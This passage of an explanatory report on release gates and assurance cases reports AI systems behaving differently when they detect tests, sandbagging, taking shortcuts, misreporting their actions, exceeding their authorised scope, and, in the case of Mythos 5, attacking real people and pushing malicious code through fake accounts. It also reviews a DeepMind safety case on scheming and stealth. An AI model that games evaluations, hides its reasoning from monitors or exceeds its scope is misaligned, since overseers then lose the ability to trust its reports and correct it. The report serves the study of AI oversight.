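4. Every accepted doubt has a reason, an owner and an expiry date.
5. For every planned check, a log shows that it ran on the version awaiting release and returned a result.

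The record for the first candidate could look like this:

| Condition | State of the record | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | No claim still needs support. | Yes |
| Defeaters | A reviewer showed that restarting the server during an alert lost the message. The agent rewrote the module, and the team repeated the tests. | Yes |
| Limits | Messages in other languages exceed the limit. | No |
| Accepted doubts | The phone network may delay an alert, so the app also tells patients to call if they get no reply. The head nurse owns this doubt, which expires on 30 June 2027. | Yes |
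| Checks | Of 415 planned checks, 412 passed and three returned no result. | No |

The second condition would have blocked the module before the rewrite, because the defeater about restarts had turned out to be true. The expiry date in the fourth row also limits the authorisation, so after 30 June the clinic may keep using the system only if somebody has reviewed the doubt again.

A report that left out checks without results, as the healthcare platform's did, would make the last row look like a success, with a pass rate of 100%. Suppose the three checks had failed to start because a password had expired, and they pass once the team renews it.

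That leaves the classifier. The team tested it on urgent messages from three operating conditions:

| Condition | Share of urgent messages | Missed in testing | Proportion | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, main language | 80% | 20 of 2,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Dictated, main language | 15% | 6 of 400 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Other languages | 5% | 9 of 60 | 15% | 25% |

The classifier misses 1.8% of urgent messages when conditions are weighted by use, far fewer than the receptionists miss. Even if the miss rate in every condition were at its upper limit, the average would be only 2.8%. A rule based on the average would allow release, but the clinic's rule blocks it. For messages in other languages, even the one-sided lower limit on the miss rate is about 8%, so the claim for those patients is almost certainly false, and testing the same classifier on more messages would not help.

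The clinic could retrain the classifier or restrict its use, for example by sending every message in another language straight to a nurse. If it restricts the system, it needs new evidence that the software recognises these messages and that the nurses have time to read them. Releasing the original system to 5% of patients would not solve the problem, because the miss rate would be the same for patients in the pilot who write in other languages.

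### More evidence where failure does more harm

A kettle and an aircraft shouldn't need the same amount of evidence. In aviation, engineers first determine the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. DO-178C then sets the number of objectives that the developers must meet, and how many of them need somebody independent of the work:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
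|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that need independence rises from 5 to 30. Software whose failure could do more harm therefore needs somewhat more checking, and someone other than its developer must do much more of it.

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each hazard by severity (S, up to 3), how often drivers are in a situation where it matters (E, up to 4), and how hard it is for them to prevent harm (C, up to 3). For hazards that count on all three scales, the standard's table amounts to adding the grades:

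| S + E + C | Required safety integrity level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, the strictest |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

If engineers gave a car's unexpected full braking the highest grade on every scale, the grades would add up to 10 and the strictest methods would apply. The level determines which methods and reviews the developers should use, but like a DO-178C level, it does not measure how likely the software is to be free of faults.

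ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when a system works as built, such as when a camera network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Developers must define acceptable risk, examine known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk before release. The result can be a recommendation to accept the system, accept it under conditions or reject it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on safety requirements, data sets, testing and an assurance argument for AI components.

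UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires independent assessment and a safety case, and lists at length what the case must address. But it doesn't prescribe how safe the product must be, so the manufacturer has to set and defend its own limits.

In 2025, the robotaxi operator Waymo published approval guidelines titled *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They treat the approval of each new software version as an assessment of the remaining risk. They describe who takes part in the approval and propose criteria that other companies could apply to different technology. Waymo cautions, however, that the criteria depend on a company's wider safety management, so another manufacturer can't simply copy them.

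### Public rules on acceptable risk

In some fields the law requires a release criterion. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can steer and control their speed within a lane. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. The approval authority tests the car and has the manufacturer's safety concept audited. Negotiators have since written a broader regulation for automated driving systems, in which the manufacturer's safety case is central.

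The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles has manufacturers define acceptance criteria from accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. It gives an indicative figure of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three from the section on test results. Manufacturers therefore have to combine driving with simulation, analysis and data on less serious events.

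The EU's AI Act has similar requirements, taking effect in stages, for the systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, though the Act doesn't set the thresholds. They must also judge that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable, so a low overall risk isn't enough if the risk from one hazard is unacceptable.

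### How OpenAI holds back a model

The makers of general-purpose models largely write their own release criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently minimise them during development.

A model that reaches a capability level can still be released, but it must meet stricter requirements, much as aviation software must at a higher software level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release.

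Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had scrapped the October launch after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

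Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, identified two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions. Both concern behaviour, so a rule based only on dangerous capabilities would have missed them. Less accurate reporting also weakens other evidence, because an assurance case for software the model writes may rely on its reports.

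The decision shows that a developer can stop a major product shortly before launch, but not how often the same process releases a model it should have stopped. To judge that, outsiders would need the limits, the date the company set them, and the margin by which each model passed or failed.

OpenAI has also begun to apply gates before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the shelving became public, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during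 internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. A gate before internal use matters because an agent used inside the company can cause harm even if it is never released to customers.

One clause in OpenAI's rules weakens the principle of fixing criteria in advance. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it (Fortune, 2025).

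One argument for the clause is that withholding a model may prevent little harm if its dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere. But if every developer reserved the same right, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The promised conditions reduce this danger only if someone outside the company can check them.

Public rules now overlap with these private ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define in advance which systemic risks are acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the risks meet those criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices relate to such obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for the company's own decisions and may define catastrophic risk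 differently.

### The cost of blocking a good system

A cautious rule also blocks systems that are good enough. Take the limit of 0.25 again and compare a rule that requires only a measured failure rate below 0.25 with one that requires an upper limit of at most 0.25. The table gives the chance of release:

| True failure rate | Measured rate, 100 tests | Upper limit, 100 tests | Upper limit, 1,000 tests |
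|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (acceptable) | 95% | 46% | Over 99% |
| 0.27 (unacceptable) | 29% | 1% | 0.1% |

With 100 tests, the stricter rule nearly always stops the unacceptable system, but it also stops the acceptable one more than half the time. With 1,000 tests, it makes few mistakes of either kind. A team whose rule blocks too many good systems should therefore consider testing more before it relaxes the limit. For instance, the clinic tested only 60 urgent messages in other languages, and a single miss would have exceeded its 5% limit. A classifier that truly missed 1% would have passed only about 55% of the time.

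Adding gates also makes it more likely that a good system will be refused, because it has to pass every one. Faulty gates make this worse. In Sion and April's experiment, mistaken tests blocked correct programs. Srivastava hypothesizes, but has not tested, that his rules stop decisions experts consider unsupported without stopping many they consider justified. Krueger and colleagues prefer wrongful refusal where a loss of quality might go unnoticed.

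How much caution makes sense depends on the two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm from releasing an unacceptable system, B the benefit lost by blocking an acceptable one, and P the probability that the system is acceptable. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if:

(1 − P) × H < P × B, which means P > H / (H + B)

P must exceed 95% if wrongful release is 19 times as bad as wrongful blocking, and 99.9% if it is 999 times as bad. P is a judgement about the system, not the confidence level of a test. The formula also ignores whom each error harms. In the clinic, a wrongful release harms patients, while some of the benefit of release is money saved on receptionists. Cuneo and colleagues accordingly rule out using cost or revenue targets to override legal and other binding duties.

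Blocking a release can also cause harm, because the old software or process stays in use. If the new version repairs a security hole that attackers are already exploiting, blocking it over a failed check on an unrelated feature may leave every user exposed. The clinic's receptionists miss 5% of urgent messages overall, but they might miss 20% of those in other languages. The classifier missed 15% of those in testing, so blocking it could leave these patients worse off. However, the upper limit on its miss rate is 25%, so the test can't establish that the classifier is better. The clinic should measure how many of these messages receptionists miss before it assumes that the old arrangement is safer.

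### Who should decide

The people a system puts at risk seldom have a say in whether it is released. Developers know the system best, but they also gain most from its release. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may sincerely come to see a serious doubt as a minor one. Regulators are biased toward caution, because the public will blame them for an accident with a system they approved but will rarely notice the people a blocked system would have helped.

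At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisers are separate from the people who decide, but everyone involved belongs to the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings can make a poor decision harder to defend, but evaluating a system does not by itself give them the power to stop it.

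For systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires the person who authorises release to be neither the evaluator nor the business owner. He permits exceptions to his rules if the record names a reason, an approver and an expiry date. An exception allows release without changing the status of the claim, so an unresolved claim stays unresolved. In an emergency such as the security hole, the team can therefore release quickly without hiding the failed check. But if the same executive signs an exception for every release, the gates no longer constrain releases, so somebody outside the project should count the exceptions and be able to refuse new ones.

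In the clinic, the medical director could set the 5% limit after consulting patients, including those who write in other languages. The developers would supply the evidence, and an assessor who doesn't report to them would judge the claims. The director could still refuse a system that met all five conditions, for example because of a new risk that the rule doesn't cover. Overriding a failed condition should require a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

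## How independent reviewers test a case

Even an assessor with no stake in the launch receives the assurance case from people who want the system to pass. Critics regard this as the main weakness of the approach, because people asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and miss dangers.

Confirmation bias also affects people who have nothing to gain. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers go up by two, proposed triples such as 8, 10 and 12, were told that these fitted, and then announced the wrong rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so a triple chosen to break their guess, such as 1, 2 and 10, would have shown them their mistake. Similarly, an engineer asked to show that a kettle is safe will order an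 insulation test, while one asked how it could injure somebody will soon think of boiling water.

### Leveson's criticism and the Nimrod Review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, applied this point to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. Hazard analysts assume that a system can cause an accident and look for ways it could. Someone writing a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, and can do this by collecting favourable evidence. Leveson also wants engineers to design safety into a system from the start, because an argument written after the design is finished comes too late to change much.

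In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for this type of aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. He found that those involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying.

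According to the Nimrod Review, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was the fire hazard from a hot air duct close to fuel pipes, the probable cause of the accident. The project team later classified this hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, nominally the independent reviewer, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports, so nobody independent had tested the safety case.

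### What explicit arguments make easier to find

Defenders of assurance cases reply that engineers hold optimistic beliefs with or without a written argument, and that outsiders can challenge a belief only if somebody writes it down. For example, "The Nimrod is safe because it has flown for 30 years" is easy to challenge once it appears as a step in the argument. A reviewer could ask whether the aircraft had the same equipment and refuelling procedures throughout that time.

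The Nimrod case supports this reply up to a point. The open hazards were in the reports, where a reader could have counted them. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the work of the people who operate the equipment. Even so, a written case helps only if a reviewer has the time and motive to look for faults in it.

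There is little empirical evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and listed the evidence for and against each. The evidence came mostly from experience and case studies, and included no controlled trial that counted accidents.

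Such a trial would be very hard to run because serious accidents are rare. Suppose safety cases halved the rate of major accidents on oil platforms from one in 1,000 platform-years to one in 2,000. Researchers would need about 45,000 platform-years with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Historical comparisons are also hard to interpret. After the Piper Alpha fire, for instance, Britain introduced offshore safety cases along with a new regulator and other new rules, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes.

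To test whether explicit arguments help reviewers find flaws, researchers could plant flaws in assurance cases and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without an explicit argument. This would not show whether companies then fix the flaws.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that case using Assurance 2.0 and shows in detail what outside reviewers can find.

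DeepMind's top claim is that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned. This avoids having to prove that the model has the right goals. The argument has two branches:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| What harm requires | To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. | Published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats |
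| What the model lacks | The model does not have both. | Five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness |

Stealth here is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, and using them to reach a goal. Put as a formula:

(harm ⇒ stealth ∧ awareness) ∧ (¬stealth ∨ ¬awareness) ⇒ ¬harm

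The logic is valid, and DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. The reviewers still recommend arguing that it lacks both. For example, a case that showed only a lack of stealth would fail if a model could do severe harm without stealth.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their experience covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, although some had never worked on a safety case. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The work had seven steps:

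1. Study safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Read DeepMind's case separately and write down first doubts.
3. Examine its scope, its purpose and the validity of its logic.
4. Build a model of the system that the claim is about.
5. Work out ways in which the system could cause severe harm, and develop four of them.
6. Weigh the evidence and search for counterexamples to the theory.
7. Write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

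The reviewers worked alone before they discussed a topic, so that neither DeepMind's opinion nor a colleague's would limit what they looked for. This seems to have been worthwhile, because Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that many of the later findings were already in the reviewers' combined lists of first doubts. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety assurance spotted problems more readily.

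That result also does not show how much the structured method added, because the team had studied the method before the first reading and there was no comparison group of experienced readers working without it. Some early doubts were also lost during the review, including the concern that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial. Two members who weighed the evidence with confirmation measures said the exercise helped their thinking, but they did not find the results directly useful.

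### An undefined harm and a disputed premise

DeepMind's case doesn't define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold they could test, so they set their own, which a single incident meets if it causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

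They then attacked the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's first branch needs this premise, because it infers from human employees how much stealth an AI model would need. The reviewers offer these counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.
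- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

In both incidents, a single change got through ordinary controls and did enormous damage without any stealth. But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's text is about deliberate, covert action. The reviewers briefly mention a third example that fits better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion through a fairly junior trader. Few people would call him one of the world's most skilled deceivers, but he had concealed unauthorised trades while under ordinary oversight.

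The case does not define severe harm. The counterexamples refute its premise if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but perhaps not if it means significant harm to humanity. DeepMind could defend the premise by choosing the higher threshold, but the case would then not cover a disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike's.

### Narrow tests and broad claims

On the second branch, the reviewers separated what DeepMind had measured from what it concluded:

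| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks. | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth in its deployment. | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tasks. | Moderate |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness in its deployment. | Weak |

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail for lack of persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation. The reviewers think two of the five stealth tests give DeepMind meaningful support. In one of the others, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which counts slightly against the claim.

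The tests also cover only part of the system. The reviewers' model of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, access rights, safety monitors and human overseers. DeepMind tested only one, the language model. A deployed agent may not need to work out its situation if its memory and instructions supply that information.

DeepMind listed many weaknesses in its own argument. For example, AI models may act too fast for human overseers, companies may have economic reasons to oversee them less closely, and the human results used for comparison are few and noisy. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that it had accepted these weaknesses as residual doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires a team to estimate the risk from each doubt it accepts and explain why that risk is acceptable, but the reviewers found neither an estimate nor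 an explanation.

### DeepMind's purpose and the limits of public documents

These objections matter most if DeepMind relied on the case to decide on deployment, and the reviewers could not tell whether it did. DeepMind's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers' list of possible purposes included supporting a deployment decision, publishing a reusable template and preempting regulation. In the end, they applied the standards for a deployment decision. The case would deserve a milder verdict as a research paper that invites criticism. The reviewers praise it for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

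The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which explained before the project what it had meant by the top claim and could comment on a draft near the end. They understood that the broad wording was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This answers the objection that the claim had accidentally become broader than the argument, but it makes the premise about oversight even more important, and the case does not contain the evidence needed to support that premise.

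A review based on public documents can show that a published argument is incomplete, but not that the missing work was never done. DeepMind may have a confidential hazard analysis that is detailed, along with a confidential model of the whole system and confidential records of how well its overseers perform. The reviewers also couldn't find out whether "internal deployment" meant use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

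The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it. They recommend that developers state what further evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument, and give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

Reviewers who set out to find danger are biased too. They can always add another objection, so a long list doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also count breaches of their preferred notation's rules as findings, and a developer could fix some of these without making the system safer. The useful objections are those that could change the decision, such as the missing evidence on oversight.

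### Tests that the model recognises

One of the reviewers' counter-cases concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. DeepMind concluded that the model lacked situational awareness because it failed tests of that ability. But a model with good situational awareness could recognise the tests and would have a reason to fail them. The results are therefore trustworthy only if the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the tests were meant to establish.

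The problem is larger for tests of behaviour, where a model only has to behave well while it suspects a test. Recall the strong relay test, which raised confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 because good relays passed 98% of the time and bad ones 5%. Suppose a behavioural test is equally strong as long as the model doesn't notice it. Now suppose a badly behaved model notices the test 96% of the time, and always passes when it does. Its chance of passing becomes:

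0.96 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.962

Confidence after a pass is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.962) ≈ 0.505, so the test provides almost no evidence, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

The figure of 96% is realistic for how often a model notices that it might be in a test. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may consider this without behaving differently, so the calculation describes the worst case. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

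Reading a model's written reasoning is also a less dependable way to tell whether it recognised a test, given AISI's results. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relays that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model could therefore recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning.

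Measuring the effect on behaviour requires a comparison. For peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the comparison was a task with a tempting shortcut, run with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

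An assessor who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on this task when nobody mentions a test. The experiment took a couple of days, the table covers only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the method is simple enough for any assessor to copy.

Developers publish more about how often models recognise tests than about what difference it makes. In audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that test awareness was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

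Without such estimates, it is unclear why test results improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a security incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. An assurance case that cited the improvement would need to rule out evaluation awareness as the cause.

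If a model may have recognised a test, assessors should still treat a failure as a serious defeater, but a pass adds little support. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real.

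### Language models as reviewers

Human review is slow. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers with this much to read may check the presentation and neglect the argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help.

In one study, four models reviewed four assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and converted to structured text. The cases covered two driving systems, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server. The models had to rate each case and suggest improvements under four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the argument can be followed, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of instructions and five repetitions, this produced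 960 reviews.

The study doesn't measure how well the models agree with experts, because Yu and colleagues had no public set of expert reviews to compare them with. Instead, one of the researchers rated all 960 reviews, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. These are the average ratings for usefulness when the models received step-by-step instructions and a worked example, on a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful):

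| Model | Following the argument | Structure | Completeness and clarity | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

The models did best on structure, most of which ordinary software can check without error. They were less useful at criticising the argument, where human reviewers most need help.

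Yu and colleagues also measured how far the four models agreed with one another in their ratings of the cases, using Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low when nearly all ratings fall on the same one or two values, as they tended to here, so the models may have disagreed less than these figures suggest. Still, a team can't treat the same rating from two models as independent confirmation.

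The errors were of several kinds:

- **Invented problems.** In the case for the medication pump, two different goals had the label G3. One had no support and the other did. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support.
- **Missed gaps.** All four models overlooked some goals that the authors had marked as undeveloped, and some duplicate labels.
- **Missing context.** The models criticised references to outside documents that they had not received.
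- **Generic advice.** Without step-by-step instructions, three of the four models often made suggestions too vague to act on.

They also made useful discoveries. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that nothing supported the claim that the pump prevents overdoses, and suggested which test results to add.

All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so these scores probably understate what a language model can do now. The lack of a comparison with experts matters more. A false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to dismiss, but if a model misses a fatal flaw and the team treats the lack of objections as approval, the review fails as QinetiQ's did for the Nimrod. The usefulness ratings don't show how often that would happen. To find out, researchers would have to give the models cases with known flaws and count how many flaws they miss.

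## Keeping the case valid after release

A test report from March remains true of the version that engineers tested, but the system and its surroundings keep changing, so the report may no longer support claims about the system now in use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this is an inference from a claim about something measured to a claim about something useful. Repeating all the work after every change would take too much effort, so the team has to find out which of these inferences the change broke.

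### What to reopen after a change

Suppose the clinic has released its message system and sends messages in other languages straight to a nurse. Five kinds of change would affect its assurance case differently:

| Change | Reopen | May stand |
|---|---|---|
| The environment shifts: more patients write in other languages. | The claim that nurses have time to read these messages, and any average weighted by use | Miss rates for typed and dictated messages, and evidence on the alert module |
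| The developers retrain the classifier. | All its test results, in every condition | Evidence on the alert module, and the test messages themselves if nobody trained on them |
| An agent rewrites the alert module. | Tests, proofs and reviews of the module, including the tests that followed the defeater about restarts | The classifier's results |
| A supplier replaces the library that sends alerts. | Tests of complete alerts, and any proof that trusted the old library | Proofs about code that doesn't use the library |
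| An assumption fails: the phone company no longer delivers alerts within minutes. | Every claim that relies on prompt delivery, and the accepted doubt about delays | Test reports that did not involve the phone network |

Retraining reopens every condition because training that improves one can make another worse.

Srivastava proposes recording such dependencies before anything changes. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, their versions and a date for review. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on how heavily the evidence relies on the changed component:

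| Size of change | Evidence relies on it critically | Evidence relies on it to some extent | Evidence barely relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but not a new decision. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported is unresolved again. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so that teams have no incentive to leave the list blank.

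The weak point in Srivastava's approach is measuring the size of a change. A coding agent can remove an access check by deleting one line, and the deletion looks like a patch. A team should therefore grade changes by what they could affect. Srivastava also leaves out the combined effect of many patches and advises each organisation to set its own limit.

In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) asks which old evidence is enough for the properties a change must preserve. One Rust program had passed tests of all 30 combinations of state and event, but had failed tests of longer event sequences. The old evidence was enough for a change that had to preserve only single steps, but no selection of it was enough for a change that also had to preserve sequences. Old tests can also miss a new requirement. A version of Pong passed all 21 of its tests although the horizontal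 share of the ball's speed was 0.481, below a newly required minimum of 0.5.

### Safety performance indicators

A team knows when it has retrained a model, but it may not notice changes in the conditions where the model operates. The standard UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. A breach of the limit counts against that claim. Smooth cornering, for example, can be measured and makes the ride more pleasant, but it is not a safety performance indicator unless a claim depends on it.

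Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as pedestrians that one sensor missed.

The limit often applies to a whole fleet. Suppose the case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has driven 10 million. If incidents are independent and occur at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of at least one by then is 10%, so a single incident is weak evidence that the true rate is higher. The chance of two or more is only 0.5%, so the claim should be reopened after a second incident.

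### From incidents to a suspended service

In autumn 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries. AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026) places eight of the construction-zone incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

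The matching claim in a safety case would be that the cars stay out of closed lanes, and the indicator would count entries into those lanes. Suppose the limit was based on an average of two entries in such a five-week period. If entries were independent, eight or more would occur by chance in about one period in 900, so eight entries would cast serious doubt on the claim. An alarm set to go off at the sixth entry would have given warning two entries earlier, and it would be false in fewer than 2% of periods.

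On 6 November, Waymo sent out a software update meant to reduce these entries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to the company's permit. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order covered only California. It later recalled the software in all 4,488 vehicles, but had no final fix by late November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

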